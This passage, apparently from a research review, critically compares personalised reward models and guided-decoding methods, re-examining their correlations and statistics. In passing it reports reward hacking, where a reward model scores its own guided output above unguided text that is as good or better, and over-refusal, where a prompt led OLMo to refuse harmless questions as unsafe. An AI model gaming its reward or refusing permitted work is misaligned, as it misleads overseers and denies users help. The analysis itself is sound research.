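The methods differ in how they represent a person. LoRE, for example, learns several basic rewards from everyone's choices and finds a separate mix of them for each user, while MPU gives each user a small neural network. For comparison, Rezk and colleagues trained "global" reward models on everyone's choices, with no personal part. All the reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for TLDR and 0.5 billion for the other two datasets.

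In guided decoding, the reward competes with the base model's own probabilities. Rezk and colleagues therefore introduced policy accuracy, which uses the full score from ARGS-style decoding:

score(response) = Σ [log p(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far, with the token added)]

The sum runs over every token in the response. Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. Suppose the reward terms favour the preferred response by 1 point, but the base model's log-probabilities favour the rejected one by 3. With w = 1, the reward model ranks the pair correctly but the full score does not.

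The table gives the TLDR results with the largest base model.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (not personalised) | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global, version 2 | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Base model alone | | 64.6% |

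LoRE was the only method that ranked choices better than the unguided base model. The second global model ranked pairs worse than chance by itself, yet its policy accuracy was close to the third-best, presumably because that accuracy came mostly from the base model. Across the methods, τ between the two measures was 0.31 with the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. On PRISM, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on ranking accuracy to choose a reward model.

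### Few methods and few users

The correlations are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. Only eight methods in the TLDR table have both measures. With the largest base model, the Pearson correlation between the two measures is 0.11, and for eight independent methods a 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.65 to 0.76. Leaving out just one method, LoRE, changes the correlation to about −0.56. The results show that a reward model with high ranking accuracy can fail to guide decoding, as MPU did, but they don't establish how often that happens.

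Rezk and colleagues also measured policy accuracy on only one PRISM pair from each of the 139 new users, because it took a lot of computation, so each accuracy has a standard error of about four points. They describe a "complete ranking inversion" in which VPL had the highest policy accuracy although the global reward model ranked pairs much better. But VPL led by only 1.9 points with the smallest base model and 1.2 with the next, and the global model was ahead with the two largest.

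The sampled pairs also seem to have been unusually easy. The global model ranked 77.9 per cent of them correctly, but only 64.5 per cent of all the new users' held-out pairs, and all nine reward models did better on the sample than on the full set. The two measures agree more closely when ranking accuracy comes from the full set. The correlation, calculated from the published averages for the 7-billion-parameter base model, rises from 0.53 to 0.65, but with only eight methods it still can't be distinguished from zero.

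Policy accuracy also has a flaw that comes from its formula, which adds up one reward per token. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so adding 0.1 to every reward should make no difference. It doesn't affect guided decoding, because every candidate for the next token gains the same 0.1. But it raises the policy score more for longer responses. With w = 1, a response of 20 tokens gains 2 points and a response of 30 tokens gains 3, which can reverse their order. Two reward models that would lead to exactly the same text can therefore have different policy accuracies. The score for the base model alone avoids this effect because it is an average per token, so guided and unguided models aren't compared on quite the same basis.

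The global model's policy accuracy on PRISM was 64.51 per cent with all four base models, from the smallest to the largest, so the rewards seem to have completely outweighed the base model in this case. If so, the fall from 77.9 per cent must come from adding up rewards for unfinished text, which the reward model had not learned to score.

### Pref-LaMP

Even a method that ranks choices correctly with its full score may write something the user wouldn't like. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, which contains both preference pairs and texts by the same people. It takes researchers' abstracts and titles from LaMP. The preferred response is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. In an earlier version, language models wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise their style, so Rezk and colleagues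 switched to titles written by people.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter base model. ROUGE-1 is scored from 0 to 100 against the author's title. In the last column, each reward model compares the output it guided with the unguided model's output.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Self-scored win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
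| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.07 | 96.3% |
| Global, version 2 | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.91 | 84.4% |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.17 | 99.8% |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.92 | 69.9% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| MPU | 65.3% | 64.8% | 45.56 | 61.5% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.82 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.57 | 48.4% |
| No guidance | | | 45.46 | |
| In-context learning, random examples | | 74.7% | 47.42 | |
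| In-context learning, retrieved examples | | | 48.90 | |

The global model and LoRE had almost identical ROUGE-1 scores even though their ranking accuracies were 19 points apart. Across the four base models, the correlation (τ) with ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11 for ranking accuracy, from −0.16 to −0.02 for policy accuracy, and from −0.19 to −0.03 for the self-scored win rate. With nine reward models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

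The win rates show why self-scoring misleads. GenARM's own scoring rated its output above unguided output in 99.8 per cent of cases, and in 100 per cent with the smaller base models, yet its titles were slightly further from the authors' own titles than the unguided ones were. Rezk and colleagues call this severe reward hacking, but a harmless difference could have a similar effect. If the unguided model put its titles in quotation marks, for instance, a reward model trained on bare titles might score the guided version higher almost every time, while ROUGE would ignore the punctuation.

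### What Pref-LaMP's rankings measure

The ranking test in Pref-LaMP may have little to do with personal taste, because the rejected title describes a different paper. If an abstract is about bed nets and malaria in Kenya, a title about malaria vaccines in Ghana is wrong for any author, and a reward model can learn to reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract. The results are consistent with this, since the global model, which had no information about individuals, ranked titles as accurately as the best personalised one.

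A reward model trained this way would also help little during writing. The base model is given the right abstract and will rarely generate a title for another paper. Its uncertainty is about wording, such as whether to use a question or a colon, and the training pairs contain only indirect evidence about that. The lack of a relationship between ranking performance and writing performance on Pref-LaMP may therefore come from how Rezk and colleagues built the pairs. A stricter test would ask authors to choose between two accurate titles for their own paper.

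Text generated with six of the nine reward models also had almost the same ROUGE-1 score, between 45.2 and 46.0, which leaves little difference for any measure to predict. The correlations therefore depend heavily on the three low scores, two of which may each come from a single failed run. LoRE-Alt's average of 41.07 has a standard deviation of 8.42 between runs. If there were three runs, as the published figures suggest, this fits two at about 45.9 and one at about 31. At all four sizes, the same calculation puts LoRE-Alt's two good runs level with the global model. VPL's figures fit a similar pattern. If this reading is right, LoRE-Alt was unstable, perhaps because the reward weight was too high for one run, and there is no evidence that accurate ranking made its text worse.

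Two measures conflict more clearly for the second global model. Its policy accuracy was 78 or 79 per cent, the highest of any guided method at every size, so anyone choosing a reward model by that measure would have chosen this one. But its titles were further from the authors' than unguided titles were at every size, by 6.6 to 11.1 points, which is too consistent to blame on one bad run.

### In-context learning against guided decoding

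Rezk and colleagues found that putting eight of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward model, provided the base model was large enough.

| Base model | No guidance | Best guided decoding | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
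| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

With the largest model, using examples from the user's record that resembled the new abstract scored 2.9 points higher than using the best reward model. For typical nine-word titles, that is about one more matching word in every four titles. Using more than eight examples helped further.

This is good evidence that in-context learning is a practical choice for writing titles, but the comparison gave it an advantage. The reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters throughout, while in-context learning could use the full ability of a base model fourteen times as large. The tuning, however, favoured guided decoding, because the researchers chose the reward weight using ROUGE-1, along with policy accuracy and a measure of fluency.

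The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the user's own titles. Salemi and colleagues' LaMP results suggest that examples help mostly by covering a similar subject, so eight titles by other people in the same field might have helped nearly as much. Rezk and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Dong and colleagues found the opposite for in-context learning. With three similar past choices in its prompt, LLaMA-2-7B predicted users' choices no better than guessing. The two results barely conflict, because the experiments differ in so many ways. LLaMA-2 is an older model, its prompt held three examples rather than eight, and predicting a choice between two good replies is harder than recognising which title belongs to an abstract. Rezk and colleagues did not report in-context results for TLDR or PRISM, which would have allowed a closer comparison.

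### How well ROUGE agrees with other judgements of the text

All of this uses ROUGE-1 as the outcome, but other measures of closeness rank responses differently. Ma and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with BLEU in their study of choosing among 64 samples. Among the responses to a single prompt, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the dataset. When they averaged the scores for each prompt and compared prompts, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.78. The measures agree more about which prompts are easy than about which response is best, so a high correlation over a mixed set of prompts can hide disagreement about which response a decoding method should choose.

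A language-model judge may come closer to human opinion. *CARD* (2026), which describes another reward-guided decoding method, reports that a judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.73 for scholarly titles, 0.68 for headlines and 0.66 for tweets. It attributes the lower figure for tweets to people's differing tastes in informal writing.

An LLM judge's advantage over word-overlap measures such as ROUGE and BLEU seems to shrink as the task gets harder. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) compares how accurately these measures recognise personal style in three settings. Overall, GPT-4.1 was right 81.5 per cent of the time and ROUGE-1 72.2 per cent. In the hardest setting, ROUGE-1 fell to 61.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU and two other versions of ROUGE could have been due to chance. ROUGE is a weak measure of style, but there may be no clearly better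 automatic measure for the hardest cases.

### Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Rezk and colleagues. In *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026), they claim that ranking accuracy does predict the quality of personalised answers if the preference pairs isolate personal needs.

The questions and each asker's list of points come from LaMP-QA. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one meant to cover the points and one meant to avoid them. It was given ten posts from the asker's history and a limit of 100 words per answer. Five annotators and a final checker reviewed all 2,830 pairs of answers. They sent answers in 156 pairs back for rewriting, and then answers in 26 pairs a second time.

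Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 75.94 per cent on lifestyle questions, but it may have had an advantage in judging its own answers. Its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent when it could also see the list of points, so the pairs have clear answers for a scorer that knows what the user wants. Giving reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate, but performance recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted list of points.

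Style explains some of the above-chance accuracy. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer in 61 to 65 per cent of pairs, and one given only features such as length and punctuation did about as well. Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone isn't enough to separate the answers. But three of the six reward models in their downstream test scored between 61 and 63 per cent on arts questions, no better than the word-counting classifier on those questions. The classifiers, however, had the advantage of being trained on pairs from the benchmark itself.

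### Six reward models

To test whether the benchmark predicts outcomes, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to steer a very small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the first test, each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. In the second, they used PPO to retrain the base model with each reward model. A larger Qwen model then judged how well the answers covered the user's points, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model alone scored 0.136 on average. Ranks are in brackets.

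| Reward model | Average accuracy on the pairs | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

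Spearman's rank correlation with accuracy is 0.26 for Best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A random ordering of the models would produce a correlation at least as high as the benchmark's about a third of the time for Best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for PPO. The least accurate reward model came second in both tests. Removing it would raise the Best-of-16 correlation to 0.70, which shows how unstable a result from six models is.

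Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area and has a narrow confidence interval. This shows that they measured these six models precisely, but not whether the same relationship would hold for another model.

The paper's main evidence is a set of measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. One of these, NDCG, comes from research on search engines. In the version used here, the six models are worth 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from best to worst true rank, and models further down the predicted ranking count for less. The benchmark scores 0.918 out of 1 for Best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for two sets of pairs from earlier work.

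That score reflects little more than the correct placement of one model, InternLM2 7B, which was both the most accurate on the pairs and the best in practice. If the best model is ranked first, NDCG can't fall below about 0.90, even if the other five are in exactly the wrong order. A random ranking has a one in six chance of putting the best model first.

The test design should have favoured the benchmark, because the judge used the same questions and lists of points as the preference pairs, while the two earlier sets had no such overlap. The PPO results are especially hard to interpret, because training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. Two of the six models ended up worse than before training, and with InternLM2 20B the score on arts questions fell to 0.007. The PPO test may have been a better measure of which runs collapsed than of how well each reward model predicted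 users' preferences.

The judge chose the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs. This high agreement is unsurprising because the pairs contrast an answer written to cover the points with one written to avoid them. Agreement may be lower for 16 ordinary answers from the same small model.

### General preferences

Ranking accuracy has predicted outcomes better in studies of what most people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes 16,038 choices by Chatbot Arena users. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, using the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred example. They then put the nine retrained models on Chatbot Arena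 for six days and collected 12,190 human votes.

A reward model's accuracy on the existing human choices correlated at 0.77 with how the model retrained using it did in the votes. Coarser measures predicted the votes less well. For example, Frick and colleagues checked whether each reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots in the same order as people did, and found almost no relationship with the final votes. A reward model can get each chatbot's average quality right while making many mistakes about individual answers, which training depends on.

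The 0.77 has a wide interval, about 0.22 to 0.95 for nine models, and it is the best result among the many measures compared, so luck probably raised it. The retrained models also differed only slightly. The best would beat the worst in about 56 per cent of votes, and four of the nine finished slightly below the original model. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which people judged the new text.

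Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used far more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, mostly for new prompts written by people. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship for programming and mathematics.

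The correlation is strong partly because some of the reward models were very poor. Malik and colleagues publish individual results for 17 models, including three that they say were deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation between benchmark score and Best-of-16 result is about 0.92 across all 17, but about 0.66 without those three. A developer choosing among good reward models would therefore get less help from the benchmark than the headline correlation suggests.

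Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak base model. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less, and results on different tests stopped correlating. The relationship may be even weaker with current models, which answer most such questions correctly.

A reward model's high accuracy was a poor predictor of its results in retraining. Of the 17 reward models, three built on Llama 8B Instruct gave the best Best-of-16 results. When Malik and colleagues used these three to retrain Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO, its average score rose from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. Tulu and Llama 8B Instruct share a Llama base model but differ in their later training. Several less accurate reward models built on versions of Tulu raised the score to about 60. A correlation measured after retraining, as in Frick and colleagues'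 study, may therefore not hold for decoding.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from what they count as a good outcome. RewardBench 2 gives credit for correct answers, as do most of the tests whose results it predicts. Preference Proxy Evaluations compares past choices by Arena users with new ones. On Pref-LaMP, the reward model learns to tell one paper's title from another's. The outcome is word overlap with a title that already concerns the right paper, so ranking accuracy should be least useful there.

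The decoding method matters too. The 0.87 comes from Best-of-N, in which the reward model scores complete responses, as it does in training. Rezk and colleagues tested only token-by-token guidance, in which the reward model scores fragments, so their results don't show whether the same personalised reward models would have worked in Best-of-N. They argue that scoring fragments isn't the only problem, because GenARM was trained to score individual tokens and still didn't help. But GenARM wasn't personalised, so it couldn't have matched individual authors however well it scored tokens.

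Differences in data explain some conflicts between Rezk and colleagues and the papers that introduced the methods. The PReF paper reported good results on a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini made the choices, with exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs. Rezk and colleagues used about 27,000 choices by real participants, who hardly ever judged the same replies. PReF depends on finding users who agree about the same pairs, so this data gave it much less usable information. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRE's published code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results because of a fault in how it prepares the data.

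A difference in design explains only part of the disagreement. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model leads the published RewardBench 2 results with a score of 84.1 per cent. It was also one of the four general reward models that achieved little of the possible gain in ROUGE-L when Ma and colleagues used them to choose from 64 samples, even though they were judging complete responses. Being good at recognising correct and helpful answers evidently doesn't make a model good at recognising the wording closest to a particular reference text.

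## One method tested on different kinds of task

Studies of different tasks usually also differ in their methods, base models and measures, so comparing their results can't show how much the task matters. A few experiments keep the method fixed and change the task. In these experiments, the same method can help with one task and do harm on another, although the measure usually changes with the task.

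### Nudging

Nudging (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) is a guided decoding method designed for large models that have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. A much smaller model that has learned to follow instructions supplies a few of the larger model's words.

The large model generates text as long as its most probable next token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. When the probability falls below the threshold, the guide supplies the next word and the large model continues from there. In one example, Llama-2-70B on its own immediately gives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about basketball trials. When the guide supplies "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, Llama-2-70B works through the steps and gets the right answer.

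The rule is based on a comparison of large models before and after instruction training. The two versions differ mostly at positions where the model was uncertain before that training. With a threshold of 0.5, only 11 per cent of positions count as uncertain, but they include over 80 per cent of those where training clearly changed the preferred token.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 13 datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2 on six of those datasets. The large model has 27 billion parameters and the guide has 2 billion.

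| Task | Large model alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Large model after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 17.7 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 16.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| Working out dates | 12.5 | 30.4 | 49.9 | 69.6 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 7.6 | 33.9 | 42.7 | 11.3 |
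| Joining the last letters of words | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

Comparing Nudging with the first column exaggerates its benefit. A model of this size is capable of far more school mathematics than 6.7 per cent suggests, but without instruction training it often fails to answer in a usable form. The guide's own score is a fairer baseline. On GSM8K, Nudging gains 68 points over the first column but only 11 over the guide, and on CommonsenseQA it gains nothing over the guide. The trained model does badly on the coin task because it tends to reply that each side has a 50 per cent chance, even though the question describes exactly who flipped the coin.

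The ranking of methods also changed with the task. Fei and colleagues compared Nudging with a fixed prompt containing instructions and three worked examples. Nudging scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across the 11 benchmarks with checkable answers. On open-ended requests, which GPT-4o graded out of five, the fixed prompt was slightly ahead with Llama-2 (4.39 against 4.24) and Gemma-2 (4.45 against 4.41), and slightly behind with OLMo. A prompt that sets a helpful tone may be enough for chat. On the coin task, the same prompt led OLMo to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and the model scored zero.

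### Guides that help with one task and harm another

In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) repeated the test with nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They paired each of three small guides with each of three larger base models, making nine pairs. The six benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, science, truthfulness and safety. All six measure whether an answer is correct or safe, so the results don't directly show whether users would prefer it.

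The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the pairs, before and after Nudging. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions.

| Guide | Base model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama | 0.11 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.48 |
| Gemma | Llama | 0.11 → 0.59 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.11 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Qwen | Gemma | 0.32 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
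| Llama | Gemma | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.43 |

With the Gemma guide, the Llama base model gained 48 points in mathematics and lost 13 in truthfulness. Truthfulness probably fell because the Llama model was already better at TruthfulQA than any of the guides, which scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on their own. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so any one of the losses could be chance, but all three guides lowered the Llama model's TruthfulQA score. Qwen was the least reliable guide. When it guided a larger Qwen model, results got worse on all six benchmarks.

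Pairs in which the guide supplied more of the tokens tended to do worse, especially above about 20 per cent. The correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad token from the guide lowers the base model's confidence in its next token, which brings in the guide again. In their example, the guide supplies a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, and more errors follow.

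Limiting the guide's share of tokens doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers rejected all guidance beyond 15 per cent of tokens, GSM8K scores fell by 2 to 9 points for all four pairs they tested. Heavy intervention therefore seems to be a symptom of a poorly matched pair. It could still be a useful warning, because a developer can measure it on a few prompts before running a full benchmark.

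Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities when the base model is unsure:

mixed probability = α · (guide's probability) + (1 − α) · (base model's probability)

The guide's weight, α, is its highest token probability divided by the sum of both models' highest token probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's most likely token is also plausible under the base model. Suppose the base model gives token B a probability of 0.38 and token A 0.05, while the guide gives A 0.30 and B 0.25. Nudging outputs A, the guide's most likely token. BlendIn sets α to about 0.45, which gives A a mixed probability of 0.16 and B 0.32, so it outputs B.

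The paper's largest reported improvement over Nudging, 50 per cent, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100. On the full test sets, the gains were between 0 and 4 per cent and mostly within the margin of error. Some of the figures also conflict. Nudging with the Qwen guide and the Llama base model scored 0.03 on 100 XSTest prompts but 0.52 on the full set. A random sample of 100 is very unlikely to differ that much from the full set, so the scoring or the settings probably changed between the two tests. With the same two models, BlendIn at its default settings scored 0.29 on the full GSM8K set in the main results but 0.12 in a separate test of those settings.

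### How REAR splits the reward

The REAR score from Zhang and colleagues applies one formula to preferences, role-play, mathematics and images. It treats the base model as if it were already maximising a hidden reward. Without the user's preference in the prompt, that reward concerns only how well a response answers the question. With the preference in the prompt, the reward has a second part for satisfying the preference. The change in a response's log-probability when the preference is added then measures the second part. The score given earlier can be rearranged to show both:

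log p(response | question) + λ · [log p(response | question, preference) − log p(response | question)]

The question part counts once and the preference part λ times. For the student who dislikes games, suppose a response suggesting games has a log-probability of −60 without the preference and −62 with it, while one suggesting group study has −75 without it and −65 with it. At λ = 1, the games response scores higher, with −62 against −65. At λ = 20, the usual setting in the experiments, the group study response scores higher, with 125 against −100.

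The proof defines the preference part as whatever is left after subtracting the question part, so the split always exists mathematically. But the remainder may not match what the user cares about. For instance, if mentioning a preference makes the model write in a chattier style, REAR will reward the chattiness too.

### REAR on preferences and role-play

Zhang and colleagues used REAR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Best-of-16 and in a tree search of similar size, which scores unfinished responses line by line and continues the best branches. They compared both with Amulet, Linear Alignment and a version of Best-of-16 in which the base model judged its own responses. The first three rows below come from PrefEval. The role-play row comes from Ping-Pong and uses a five-point scale.

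| Test | Greedy decoding | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Self-judged Best-of-16 | REAR, Best-of-16 | REAR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stated outright | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Preference shown by choices (multiple-choice test) | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Preference mentioned in passing | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
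| Role-play | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

The paper reports average gains over greedy decoding of 8.4 per cent for Best-of-16 and 11.6 per cent for the tree search. These are relative gains in the unweighted average of the five rows, which have different scales. PrefEval accounts for about 94 per cent of each gain, and role-play for almost none. Even a perfect score of 5 in role-play would have raised the average by less than 1 per cent. REAR clearly helps models follow a particular preference, but its gains on Multifaceted Bench and in role-play are only 1 to 3 per cent.

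The tree search got its role-play score with λ = 1, where REAR's formula reduces to the model's ordinary probability with the character description in the prompt, so the score isn't evidence for REAR. Raising λ to 1.5 lowered the score to 2.97, the same as greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploring varied continuations line by line may let the character drift over a long conversation. Best-of-16 did best at λ = 50.

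Amulet had done well in its original tests, where the preferences were simple attributes such as concision and a reward model graded the answers. Here it barely changed the results and made role-play worse. Linear Alignment gained 6.5 points on the multiple-choice test but lost 2.8 when the model wrote an answer to a question with a stated preference. Both methods may work better for broad changes of style than for applying a specific fact, such as a dislike of jazz. The comparison also favoured REAR, because the researchers tried several values of λ for it but ran Amulet and Linear Alignment at their default settings. Selecting λ on held-out data gave λ = 20 in most cases, so this tuning probably explains little of the gap on PrefEval.

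REAR lost most of its advantage when a long, unrelated conversation came before the question. When the preference was stated outright, the tree search scored 20.1 points higher than greedy decoding after five extra turns. After 100 extra turns, it scored 7.2, only 3.2 points higher than greedy decoding. REAR can amplify a preference's effect on the model's probabilities, but after a long conversation there may be little effect left to amplify.

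In PrefEval's separate ratings, respect for the preference rose steadily with λ but helpfulness fell, so the overall score peaked at a moderate setting. Best-of-16 with REAR took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, the tree search 48 times and Amulet 92 times.

### REAR on mathematics and images

Zhang and colleagues wrote preferences for tasks that had no personal preference. For mathematics, the preference was an instruction to act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check the result. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, REAR with this instruction and 16 samples got 82.6 per cent right, against 74.6 per cent for greedy decoding without the instruction. A shorter instruction to solve the problem step by step gave 81.8 per cent, and telling the model that it was a writer of creative fiction gave 74.8 per cent.

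REAR may account for only part of the eight-point gain. The method generates its samples with the instruction in the prompt, so the instruction could have improved the solutions before REAR scored them. REAR also adds up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer. This resembles majority voting, which usually helps in mathematics by itself. Raising λ from 3 to 50 changed accuracy by less than half a point, which suggests that the weight on the preference mattered little. However, the researchers found that REAR was generally better than ordinary majority voting on four sets of problems.

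In the image test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered questions about pictures, with a written preference for answers grounded in what the picture shows. A language-model judge found invented details in 21.87 per cent of REAR's answers and 28.12 per cent of answers from greedy decoding. These percentages correspond to 21 and 27 answers out of 96, a difference of six.

These two tests show that the formula can strengthen an instruction to be careful, but they add no evidence about tailoring answers to people with different preferences.

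### Helpfulness against harm

Safety tests need to score helpfulness as well as harm, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing every request. Chittepu and colleagues combine a helpfulness score r and a harm score c into a single score, r − λc. (This λ is unrelated to REAR's.) Their method, LARA, chooses λ so that the average harm score stays just within a limit the developer sets.

Suppose a question about medicines has three candidate answers. A full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, a cautious answer has 2 and 1, and a refusal has 0 and −1. With λ = 0, the full answer wins. With λ = 0.6, the scores are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6, so the cautious answer wins. With λ = 2, the scores are −5, 0 and 2, so the user gets a refusal.

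Increasing λ never raises the average cost of the ideal steered distribution, so LARA can find the right value by repeatedly halving a range, using a small set of prompts with several sampled answers each. Any decoding method can then use the combined score with this λ. The theory covers methods that score complete responses, such as Best-of-N, but for token-by-token guidance the same λ is only a reasonable guess.

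The tests used base models with three billion parameters and prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. With Best-of-N on the Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Lower values exceeded the limit on harm, and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Token-by-token methods reduced harm but were less helpful than the unsteered model. ARGS was among the worst on helpfulness, probably because its reward model had to score partial responses.

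Those results come from a separate reward model and cost model. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same answers hardly changed with λ under Best-of-N. Across all methods and settings, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, and they recommend the separate models for this kind of test. But those models come from the group that made BeaverTails, so they may share errors with the scorers that steered the output. A correlation between the two qualities isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a safe reply to someone in danger may also be the most helpful one.

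The limit applies to the average cost, so a method could make one answer much more dangerous and still stay within the limit by making 99 others slightly safer. The calibration also depends on the prompts, so a λ chosen for ordinary questions may be too low for a service that receives many dangerous ones.

### Costs in knowledge and reasoning

Steering towards one quality can damage others that the test doesn't measure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, measured this with an adjustable dial. They froze the original model and trained one extra layer on preference pairs. During generation, the model computes logits both with and without the extra layer and combines them:

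λ · (logits with the layer) + (1 − λ) · (logits without it)

The table shows how results changed as the extra layer's strength setting rose from 0 to 1 to 2. At 0 the layer has no effect, at 1 it has its full effect, and at 2 the method doubles the difference the layer makes.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 3.1 → 20.5 → 20.9 | 5.4 → 25.7 → 31.0 |
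| Chat: score out of 10 for a follow-up question | 6.43 → 7.13 → 7.04 | 7.01 → 6.70 → 5.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3 → 56.9 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 58.4 → 61.1 |
| MMLU | 59.8 → 59.9 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 70.4 → 69.3 |
| GSM8K | 57.0 → 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 72.7 → 65.5 |

Someone who tested Qwen only on chat would choose a setting of 2 and miss a 17-point loss in mathematics. The loss on MMLU, which tests knowledge, was only two points. Llama's mathematics score improved at first and fell only slightly at the highest setting, so the loss depends on the base model as well as the task.

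Qwen's answers to follow-up questions got worse because it began to ignore the earlier conversation. In one case, it solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a car park. When it was then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it listed fashionable car colours in general. Zhu and colleagues found that lowering the steering strength for the second question largely avoided the problem. A fixed strength may therefore be unsuitable even within one conversation.

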